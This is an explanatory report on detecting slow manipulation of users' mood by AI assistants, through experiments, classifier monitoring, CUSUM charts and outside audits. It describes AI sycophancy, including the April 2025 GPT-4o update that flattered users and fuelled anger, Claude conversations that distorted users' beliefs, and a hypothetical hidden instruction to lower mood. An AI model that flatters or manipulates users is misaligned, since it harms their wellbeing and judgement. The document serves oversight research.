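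Where the company asks its survey questions also matters. Facebook put its survey invitations at the top of the news feed, so people who had stopped using the site could not take part. Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, warn that a change can look harmless on measures of engagement while driving users away. If a gloomy assistant drove off the users it upset most, the average mood of those who remained might rise. An investigator should therefore collect an email address or phone number at the start and survey everyone, including people who leave.

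### After the exposure ends

While two groups are using different assistants, researchers cannot easily separate immediate reactions from lasting change. Google faced the same problem when it studied whether people learn to ignore adverts. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes the solution. Google first gave both groups the same search page to check that they behaved alike. It then showed them different adverts, typically for about three months, before giving both groups the same page again. Any difference in that last period had to come from the adverts they had seen earlier.

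The same design would work for mood. Half of the users keep the current assistant for three months, and the other half get a version without the suspected feature. Then everyone gets the version without it. If 30% of a direct effect on mood carries over from each day to the next, less than 1% remains after four days. A difference between the groups two weeks after the switch would therefore point to something that lasts, such as a changed habit or a lost friendship.

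Hohnhold and colleagues also found a way to track a change as it developed. They showed the altered page for a single random day to people who normally saw the ordinary one, and compared them that day with people who had seen the altered page for weeks. Both groups saw the same page, so the comparison isolated the effect of longer exposure. Across ten changes to Google's adverts, people's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off. After seeing these long-term effects, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search page by about half over two years.

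*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 625 ChatGPT users in the US after changing their exposure to AI assistants. The researchers paid a random half to give up the assistants for two weeks and the rest to give them up for one day. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, but the researchers detected no effect on emotional state. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

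This suggests that the benefit lasted, but the groups may still have differed in how much they used AI. People who had gone without AI for longer reported still using it less, although the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. A clean follow-up period requires the same exposure in both groups, which a company can arrange more easily than an outside researcher.

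### Predicting months from weeks

Long experiments are expensive, so companies usually try to predict the long-term effect from the short-term one. This often works for decisions about engagement. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results 95% of the time.

The exceptions matter more for slow manipulation, because they often involve changes that please people or hold their attention at first. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more content than other users, but after two years they were less active. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that returns worse results. People search more at first because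 they haven't found what they want, but later they stop using it.

A more elaborate method, the surrogate index, combines several short-term outcomes. Researchers use data on past users to build a formula that takes, say, mood, sleep and social contact in the first two weeks and predicts wellbeing after six months. They then apply the formula to both groups in a two-week experiment. According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), this works only if the experiment is properly randomised, the change being tested affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones in the formula, and the formula holds for the people in the experiment as it did for past users.

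The flattering version of Ana's assistant could easily break the second condition. In the three-week sycophancy trial, a formula based on mood after each conversation would have predicted a benefit and missed the effect on people's satisfaction with their social lives. Past data can also mislead. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unmeasured may influence both short-term and long-term outcomes. Loneliness, for instance, may lower a person's mood both this week and in six months, even if lifting their mood this week would do nothing for them later.

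Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for a company that mostly relies on predictions, because only long experiments can show whether its predictions are right. Hardly any such experiments exist for mood, so there is little to check a formula's predictions against.

### How experiments mislead

Dropout is most harmful when one group loses more people than the other. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9% of those who gave up AI for two weeks answered the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. The first group had $80 at stake and the control group less than $6, which may explain the gap. Weighting the results to account for dropout changed them little, but weighting can correct only for characteristics the researchers measured.

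A stricter check, known as Lee bounds, removes the surplus respondents from the group with the higher response rate, first from the top of the scores and then from the bottom, and compares the groups each time. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 12 percentage points like this one could shift the result by up to about 0.25 SD in either direction. Even a two-point gap could shift it by about 0.05 SD, which is as large as the effect a mood experiment is designed to detect. Allcott and colleagues had a gap of about two points, and the improvement from leaving Facebook survived the check, while for Instagram the worst case was a very slight decline. The basic income experiment avoided the problem because its groups had almost identical response rates.

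Someone who dislikes the new version may switch to a rival, and someone in the holdout may use the feature through another account. If a fifth of a group does not get the version assigned to it, the average shift shrinks by a fifth, and the experiment needs about 56% more people to detect it. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension to block 36 AI services and check for ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but only 81% of those who finished in the two-week group had fully complied. The investigator should still compare people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied, because those who comply may be happier or more disciplined than those who don't. In their year-long survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues likewise kept the 108 returning participants who had given up chatbots and recorded their use as zero.

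A novelty effect is large in the first week and shrinks afterwards. Sigerson and colleagues describe a change to the notification badges at Pinterest that at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, and later by only 2.5%. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment, with about 300,000 users per group, in which a special page shown after an update reduced page views in the first week but had no significant effect by the end of the third. Effects can also grow. At the music service Pandora, the effects of extra adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Publishing the estimate for each week lets readers see whether the effect is growing or shrinking.

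Testing many outcomes makes false alarms more likely. At the 5% level, an experiment with 20 unrelated outcomes and no real effects has a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Allcott and colleagues had 61 outcomes, most of them political. For Instagram's effect on emotional state, the p-value was 0.016, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 1.6% of the time. After they allowed for the other outcomes, the adjusted figure was 0.14, above their threshold of 0.05. One striking outcome is less convincing when a report doesn't say how many others the researchers measured.

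Checking the data repeatedly has a similar effect. If a company looks at the accumulating results once a week for ten weeks and stops as soon as they are significant, its risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. It can still look early if it plans for this, for example by scheduling five evenly spaced looks and requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each. A dated public plan lets readers see such problems. Velez and colleagues posted theirs after randomising people but before collecting any outcomes, and listed six later departures from it. In one, they ran a check on their conversation records after seeing preliminary results, although the plan required them to run it before.

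### What a null result excludes

An experiment that finds no significant shift may have been too small to detect one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial that 155 people completed, about half in each group. Without adjusting for baseline scores, a trial of that size can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) or more. It would miss a shift of 0.05 SD almost every time.

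A null result rules out only the effects outside its confidence interval. In the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues, the group that had gone without AI for longer scored 0.076 SD better on emotional state, but the difference was not significant. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.22 SD, so the trial is compatible with no effect and also with a benefit from going without AI more than three times that of leaving Facebook.

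To claim that an effect is too small to matter, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose the smallest shift of concern, say 0.05 SD, and test whether the data rule out a shift that large in each direction. Lakens explains that this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error. An equivalence test needs slightly more people than an ordinary test for a shift of the same size. For 80% power when the true effect is zero, Lakens gives 429 people per group to exclude shifts of 0.2 SD and 1,713 to exclude shifts of 0.1 SD. His formula gives about 6,900 for 0.05 SD.

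The test also helps interpret earlier results. In the four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots, the 95% interval for emotional health extended 0.05 SD either side of zero, so the 90% interval extends about 0.04 SD. The trial therefore excludes an average effect of 0.05 SD but not one of 0.03 SD. The benefit of leaving Facebook has a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD, which is clearly above zero but below 0.1 SD. Someone who cared only about shifts of 0.1 SD or more could call it negligible.

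Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users with and without adverts valued Facebook, and their report is useful because it shows how large an effect they could have missed. The typical user without adverts would have needed $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the typical user with adverts $31.04. The 95% interval for the difference runs from $3.06 less with adverts to $1.25 more, so adverts could reduce Facebook's value to users by nearly 10%, but probably not by more. Users who saw adverts also spent 9.4% less time on the site. Researchers who measured value by time spent would have reported a clear harm that the valuations did not confirm.

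### Removing a suspected cause

The most direct experiment would secretly make an assistant gloomier for thousands of people and see whether they felt worse. This would be unethical because it could find an effect only by harming people who had not agreed to it. An investigator can usually learn the same thing by removing a suspected cause. If the current assistant tends to bring up old setbacks, the company can switch that off for a random group. This makes nobody's assistant worse, and the sample size calculation stays the same.

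This design also lets researchers study vulnerable people, whom they would have to exclude from a test that added a harmful push. But if the assistant has already led someone to lose a friend, switching to a better version may not restore the friendship, so the improvement after removal may understate the original harm. Randomly assigning new users to the two versions from their first day, as Facebook does with its holdout, would avoid this problem.

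The experiment should remove as little of the assistant as possible. Zhao and colleagues took away AI assistants altogether, so their result combines the effects of everything an assistant does, including answering questions that people would otherwise have asked a colleague or a relative. We can learn little from it about the effect of any one feature, such as tone.

An experiment that removes a suspected cause of harm still needs the usual safeguards. Participants should know that they are in a study and be able to leave, and people outside the company should review the plan. Telling participants the full purpose could change their answers, but researchers can be honest without naming the exact feature being tested. The consent form in the basic income experiment, for example, mentioned possible persuasion. Velez and colleagues set up instant alerts so that they could respond to unsafe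 conversations. The plan should state in advance how much evidence of harm will end the experiment and move everyone to the better version.

If a company discovers an instruction meant to lower users' mood, it should remove the instruction for everyone at once, rather than keep it running for a control group. It should then look for evidence of past harm in its records, especially in any earlier experiments that happened to expose only some users to the instruction.

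## Monitoring conversations inside the company

An experiment can only test for a change that someone already suspects. Finding other changes requires monitoring ordinary conversations, and usually only the company that runs the AI has the records to do this.

The provider of Ana's assistant could check whether the assistant is slowly lowering users' moods by having a language model label each conversation, for example by scoring the tone of Ana's opening message and of the replies. The provider would link each user's labels in date order, under a code instead of a name, and keep the labels but not the text. It could then compare Ana's recent weeks with her earlier ones, to avoid mistaking naturally gloomy users for harmed ones. It would also compare versions of the assistant and groups of users. If the tone of thousands of people's messages changes when they get a new version, events in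 their private lives are unlikely to be the cause. People would read a sample of conversations to check the labels.

Ana's earlier messages are a useful baseline only if the baseline period stays fixed. Suppose the tone of her messages falls steadily by 0.2 SD over 90 days. If the provider compares each day with the average of the previous 30 days, the gap never exceeds about 0.03 SD, because the baseline is falling too. A baseline from her first month would reveal most of the change. If the assistant was gloomy from her first day, she has no earlier period to use as a baseline, so the provider would have to compare her with users of another version of the assistant.

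### Three months of heavy ChatGPT use

OpenAI has tried most of these steps. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used language models to label more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected it to encourage emotional use.

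They wrote 25 classifiers, each an instruction for a language model to look for one thing. Five broad ones cover loneliness, vulnerability, compulsive use, self-esteem and dependence. The other twenty cover specific signs, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name, and run only if a related broad classifier has flagged the conversation. This saves a lot of computing, but the specific classifiers never run on conversations that the broad ones miss.

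Twelve of the specific classifiers apply to the user's messages and six to the assistant's. Separating them helps to show whether a change comes from the user or the assistant. In the randomised trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, the engaging voice triggered the assistant classifiers more often than the neutral voice did, but the users' messages did not follow the same pattern. So the classifiers can detect a change in a chatbot's manner even when users do not mirror it.

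In the longitudinal part of their study, Phang and colleagues tracked anyone who was among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on some day, for up to three months. Of the about 6,000 who spoke mostly English, most triggered any given classifier rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) cautions that platform-wide averages may not reveal effects in such a small group.

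The researchers checked the labels against a survey. It drew 4,076 responses, but only about 400 respondents had held enough conversations in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers for affection and for seeking support more often, so the labels give some indication of how people regard the chatbot. The survey did not track mood, so the labels were not checked against it.

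To look for trends, Phang and colleagues calculated the daily share of each person's conversations that triggered a classifier, and fitted a straight line through those shares. Among the roughly half of heavy users who had at least 14 days of use, most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's lines rose. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives had caused the rises.

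Some lines would rise even if nobody had changed, because a line fitted to 14 days of noisy data is seldom flat. A provider could check for this by repeatedly shuffling the order of each user's days at random. If the real slopes vary more than the shuffled ones, some users have probably changed. People entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use, and most people's behaviour becomes more ordinary after an extreme day, which may explain the falling lines.

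### A closer look at single conversations

Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, has published a study that examines conversations in more depth but does not link them to one another. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or act against their own values.

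A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and described what happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' chats. In tests, the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

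About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, and about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). When the model distorted reality, it usually did so through flattering agreement and seldom by inventing facts.

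The flattering version of Ana's assistant would rate only as "mild" on this scale, which is how Sharma and colleagues class ordinary sycophancy. Their main results concern the moderate and severe levels. Because of privacy restrictions, they also rated each conversation separately, so a hundred mild conversations with the same person would count as a hundred unrelated ones.

To study trends, the researchers used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary chats. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talk about cannot fully explain the rise. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the rise was too gradual for their release alone to explain it. Users may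 also have become more willing to confide, or different users may have started leaving ratings. A holdout group on the older model would have helped to separate these explanations.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They did so even when they had apparently come to believe something false, but not when they had acted on the model's advice and regretted it. A provider that relies on low ratings to detect problems will therefore miss cases in which the user is misled but satisfied.

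### Why most alarms are false

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this share of users amounts to 1.2 million people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives no new rate.

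With anything this rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant is harming 1 user in 1,000. A classifier flags 90% of the affected users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of the others (its specificity). Among 100,000 users, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not affected | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

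The share of alarms that are right is

90/(90 + 999) ≈ 8%

So the company would be wrong about 11 of every 12 users it flagged. If it ran the classifier every week and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 11% of unaffected users at least once within 12 weeks.

A second classifier helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Such a classifier, with the same accuracy, would keep 81 of the affected users among the 1,089 flagged and only about 10 of the others, so 89% of those still flagged would be affected. But two language models may misread the same sarcastic joke, in which case the second adds little.

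False alarms also distort estimates of how common a problem is. In the example, the classifier flags 1.09% of users, about eleven times the true rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.15% of unaffected users would produce OpenAI's figure for attachment even if nobody were attached. OpenAI acknowledges that catching more cases means raising more false alarms, but its announcement doesn't include error rates for the classifiers behind the figure.

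Reviewers can measure these errors, within limits, by reading conversations themselves. They should see unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones, without knowing which are which or which version of the assistant wrote the replies. In the example, a reviewer would have to go through the histories of about 10,000 unflagged users to find one missed case. Experts also disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether responses to sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

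The same classifier is much more useful for comparing versions of an assistant. Suppose a new version doubles the share of affected users to 2 in 1,000. The flagged share would rise from 1.09% to 1.18%. With a million randomly assigned users on each version, chance would typically produce a difference of only about 0.015 percentage points, so a gap of 0.09 points would stand out. The company would know that the new version was worse, though not which users were affected. This works as long as the new version doesn't also change how often the classifier is wrong, for example because users pick up a phrase from it that sets off the classifier.

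### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a provider with good tests can miss a change that none of them measures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

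Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users who tried it in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

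The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users gave a thumbs up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user trials relied partly on the same kind of feedback, so they were poorly suited to exposing the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how interactions evolve over time.

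OpenAI noticed the problem within days by monitoring early use and feedback. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

Monitoring protects users only if someone has the authority to act on what it finds. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. That month OpenAI also published its findings about heavy users. Its safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and nothing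 came of the idea for months.

After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned early trials with volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

A weaker or slower change might have gone unnoticed. The April update was strong and reached everyone within two days, so people could compare new replies with ones from earlier in the week. If five updates had each made the model 0.05 SD more flattering, the final version would have been 0.25 SD more flattering than the original, but each version would have seemed normal to someone used to the previous one. User trials would have favoured every update if people liked the flattery.

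The provider can guard against slow drift by keeping an old version as a fixed reference and comparing every new version with it, using a direct measure of the behaviour. If it scores one reply for each of 10,000 users on each version, the typical chance difference is about 0.014 SD, so a change of 0.05 SD from one version to the next would stand out. But the provider would need to have thought of measuring flattery, and to have decided beforehand how much total drift is acceptable. Comparing averages would still miss an assistant that flattered some users more and others less, if the changes were enough to cancel out.

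OpenAI now also tests models in long simulated conversations, in which another model plays a distressed user and responds to what the chatbot says. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that a model released in August 2026 did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in these simulations, but about the same on emotional reliance. Trials with real users found no increase in undesirable responses of either kind. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. The simulations are deliberately harder than ordinary use, so they may exaggerate the problem, but a trial with real users can easily miss an increase in such rare responses. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, again include the simulations, along with a new test called MentalHealthBench.

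### Charts for gradual change

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can detect a drift that is too small to see on any one day. Factories have long used such charts to notice when a machine is slipping out of adjustment. The chart keeps a running total of small departures in one direction. To watch for a fall in the tone of Ana's opening messages, the provider would calculate each day

new total = old total + (usual score − today's score) − allowance

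and reset the total to zero whenever it became negative. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and is usually half the shift that the provider wants to detect. Suppose her usual score is 60 with an SD of 15, as for her mood ratings, and the provider wants to detect a fall of three points (0.2 SD). The allowance is then 1.5 points. If she scores 55, 58, 63, 54 and 57 on five successive days, the total goes to 3.5, 4, 0, 4.5 and 6. An alarm sounds when the total passes a chosen threshold.

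A low threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. If the daily scores are independent and follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold | Days to detect a fall of 0.2 SD | Days between false alarms for one user | False alarms a day among a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 SD (120 points) | 50 | 170 | 5,800 |
| 15 SD (225 points) | 114 | 1,060 | 950 |
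| 30 SD (450 points) | 262 | 25,000 | 40 |

With the middle threshold, the provider would not detect the change until after Ana's three months were over, and its staff would face hundreds of false alarms a day. Both problems are worse in real conditions. With a carry-over of 0.3, bad days cluster, and false alarms would be roughly four times as frequent. If text and mood correlate at 0.58, the best figure in the earlier comparison of text measures, a fall of 0.2 SD in Ana's mood would lower her text score by only about 0.12 SD. Detection with the middle threshold would then take about seven months.

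The chart works far better on averages across users. If the provider scores one reply a day for each of 10,000 users, chance moves the daily average by about 0.01 SD. With suitable settings, a chart would detect a lasting shift of that size in about 10 days and raise a false alarm about once every two and a half years. Holidays and bad news also move the average, so the provider should chart the difference in average score between users of the current version and a holdout group.

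Thresholds should also depend on what happens after an alarm. If a group average drifts, an engineer can check what changed in the last release. This takes little work and intrudes on nobody, so the provider can respond early. An alarm about Ana might lead a stranger to read her conversations or a system to send her a worrying message. Individual alarms should therefore have a much higher threshold, or be used only when there are signs of immediate danger.

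### The price in privacy

To find out whether an assistant is lowering Ana's mood, the provider has to record when she is low, what she was discussing, and how she responded to different replies. That record would also be useful to an advertiser, or to an assistant with a hidden objective. Facebook's ability to recognise when teenagers felt insecure raised this worry long before chatbots did. The record could also leak, or pass to a new owner who wanted to use it for something else.

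Deleting the text reduces the danger but does not remove it. Phang and colleagues kept only the classifiers' labels, linked to internal user codes. This protects what people said, but a list of which users seem lonely or dependent, and on which days, is itself sensitive. Sharma and colleagues avoided such a list by not linking conversations, so they could not see slow changes. A full check for slow manipulation would need both the text and the links between conversations.

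A provider often doesn't need to keep a permanent record of every user's mood. If it suspects that a version of the assistant or a hidden instruction is causing manipulation, it can score the assistant's replies and keep only daily averages for each version. To find effects on a few people, it needs to link each person's conversations, but it could do this for a random sample of users who have agreed to it, calculate each person's trend, and then delete the daily labels. This sample may not represent all users, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

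Hand review is the most intrusive method, because a person reads the actual conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which analysed conversations donated by 130 users of companion apps, describes safeguards that a company could copy. The researchers ran language models on their own machines so that no outside company received the text, and they reworded quoted passages so that readers could not trace them.

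Some monitoring now affects how the model replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In OpenAI's own tests spanning several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns, and does not intend them for personalisation.

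These notes do not cover emotional reliance or ordinary low mood, and there is good reason to hesitate before extending them. Someone planning suicide may need the next reply to take account of yesterday's conversation. Notes on a small, slow fall in mood are much less certain to help Ana, and they would give her assistant a running record of when she was most vulnerable. If the provider tracks her mood at all, it should keep the results out of the assistant's memory and away from the advertising and engagement teams.

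## Auditing the system from outside

Outside auditors usually cannot read the company's monitoring records or order it to run an experiment. They can talk to the assistant through accounts they control, ask real users for copies of their conversations, or use the law to obtain the company's data. Controlled accounts show how the assistant's replies differ from user to user. Donated conversations can also show how users change. To learn whether the replies caused the change, auditors usually need to know which version of the assistant the company randomly assigned to each user.

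### Accounts that differ in one feature

A simulated user is a scripted or AI-driven account that plays a user. Suppose an auditor suspects that Ana's assistant gives gloomier replies to people who are already low. The auditor creates pairs of accounts for an invented woman, all with the same job, sore knee and money worries. For two weeks, one account in each pair mentions sleeping badly and cancelling plans, while the other mentions sleeping well and keeping them. Then both send identical messages for several weeks with memory switched on. If the low-mood accounts consistently get gloomier replies to the same messages, the likely cause is what the assistant has stored about them.

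The auditor should randomly choose which account in each pair plays the low mood. Both accounts should have the same subscription and region, and be used at the same times of day. Whoever scores the replies should not know which account received them. In some pairs, both accounts should play the same mood, to show how much replies differ for unrelated reasons, such as the company testing two versions of its model.

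A script keeps the user's messages identical in both conversations but cannot answer the assistant's questions, so the exchange soon becomes unnatural. An AI-driven user can answer them, but then the conversations diverge, and a gloomier reply may reflect a gloomier message. One compromise is to script the opening message of each session, let an AI write the user's later messages, and base the main comparison on the assistant's first reply in each session.

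### How many replies it takes

Suppose 10% of replies to the ordinary accounts are gloomy and 11% of replies to the low-mood accounts. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of replies needed in each group is

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no score. This gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0979)/0.01², or about 14,700.

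One conversation of 20 replies is too short to reveal the higher rate of gloomy replies. It would contain 2 on average at the ordinary rate and 2.2 at the higher one, while chance typically moves the count by 1.3. Even Ana's full three months, with 1,800 replies, would not reveal it reliably, because they would contain about 198 gloomy replies instead of 180, and chance typically moves that count by 13.

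The formula also assumes that replies are independent, but a conversation about a funeral will contain many gloomy ones. If a conversation has m replies and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the number of replies needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 replies and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9.

| Gloomy replies in the two groups | Independent replies per group | Conversations of 20 per group, correlation 0.1 |
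|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 28 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 99 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 560 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 2,100 |

Replies to the same account on different days are also slightly correlated, because they draw on the same memory. If each account holds 90 conversations and the correlation is 0.01, distinguishing a rate of 11% from one of 10% takes about 170 accounts per group. Adding accounts therefore helps more than running each one for longer. At an assumed $20 a month per subscription, 340 accounts would cost about $20,000 for three months, before paying anyone to run them.

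Scoring gloominess on a scale requires fewer replies to detect a change than labelling each reply gloomy or not, because a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a slightly gloomy reply from a despairing one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of gloomy replies corresponds to a shift in tone of about 0.055 standard deviations, which takes about 5,200 independent replies per group to detect.

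The auditor may not need to detect such a small difference. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a far more obvious change in a chatbot's manner had no measurable effect on people's general emotional health. A rise of one percentage point in gloomy replies is therefore unlikely to matter much on its own, and an auditor with a limited budget could look for a rise of five points instead. Detecting that rise takes about eight accounts per group under the same assumptions.

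### Tests over many sessions

Recent audits of AI memory show that such a test is feasible, though they did not examine emotional tone. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) investigated privacy in five commercial AI agents, using synthetic accounts and three memory settings. The researchers used the ordinary websites because the companies' APIs lack long-term memory. They logged in and solved CAPTCHAs by hand, then used software to open chats, send messages and record the answers. The software had to be adjusted for each service. For example, the companion app Replika accepted text only if it was typed one character at a time.

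*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses the cheaper alternative of building a copy of a chatbot and sending it prompts automatically. This is faster and allows many more prompts, but the copy may not behave like the real product. That risk is serious when auditing for slow manipulation, because the copy could lack both the memory and the hidden instruction that the auditor is looking for.

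*MemAudit* (2026) used simulated users to test how well an agent's memory captures what a user is like. Each simulated user has a detailed profile and a fixed answer key covering 31 characteristics, such as skills, past experiences and the kind of help they prefer, which stay the same across dozens of unrelated tasks. The main difficulty is leakage, where the simulated user states a characteristic outright and the agent can read it off the dialogue. An audit of mood has a similar problem, because any competent assistant will reply differently to an account that announces "I am depressed". The auditor therefore learns more by conveying the mood through everyday details.

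Mitchell and colleagues report that most current user simulators cover only a few sessions, and cite research in which longer simulations became unrealistic. It is also difficult to keep a simulated user's personality consistent while letting their life change, and profiles based on age or gender can produce stereotypes. Results from simulations can also differ from those in real use, as they did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6.

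A comparison of matched accounts also cannot detect a slant that affects everyone equally. If the assistant is 10% gloomier with all its users, both accounts in a pair get equally gloomy replies. To detect this, the auditor needs an outside reference, such as replies saved from an earlier version or a rival assistant's replies to the same messages. A real difference between accounts may be harmless, since a more sombre tone may be kinder to someone who is low. Simulated users have no moods, so testing with them cannot show how the replies affect a person, however many accounts the auditor uses.

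### Donated conversations

In data donation, real users give researchers their conversation records. In the EU, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) built a website that explained how to use this right to obtain a ChatGPT history and donate it. Besides the text, the files record when each message was written, which model replied and which replies the user rated. Donors then answered a survey about their background and use of chatbots.

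*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a larger collection of 202,590 conversations, gathered in February 2026 from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Each person contributed about 160 conversations on average, going back to their first use of ChatGPT. Software replaced names and places with generic labels as soon as the files arrived. Researchers could use the conversations to check whether ChatGPT's replies grew gloomier over the months, but not whether the users did, because the survey recorded only age, gender and country.

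*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) comes closer to what is needed to audit mood because it linked donated Character.AI conversations to a survey that measured wellbeing. Participants exported their conversations with a browser extension and could remove sensitive passages before uploading them.

People who donate differ from typical users. In that study, people were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single, and less likely if they had higher wellbeing or used the chatbot more intensely. The collection therefore contains too many people with low wellbeing and too few of the heaviest users, who would be the most exposed to any manipulation.

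Suppose an assistant harms 2% of its users, and those users are twice as likely to donate as everyone else. They would then make up almost 4% of donors, so the audit would report nearly double the true rate. The researchers corrected for such differences with a Heckman selection model, which first estimates each person's chance of donating, then adjusts the main results. But this correction depends on assumptions about how unmeasured reasons for donating relate to the outcome.

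Donors also drop out. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 participants finished and donated their ChatGPT histories. When the researchers invited those 767 back, 425 donated again. The participants were experienced in research studies and used ChatGPT at least weekly, so ordinary users may be harder to keep.

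With 1,252 donors, researchers could reliably detect a between-person correlation of about 0.08, equivalent to a d of 0.16 for two equal groups. To detect a d of 0.06, the top of the range for average effects in the feed experiments, they would need about 8,700 donors. At an assumed $30 each, that would cost $261,000.

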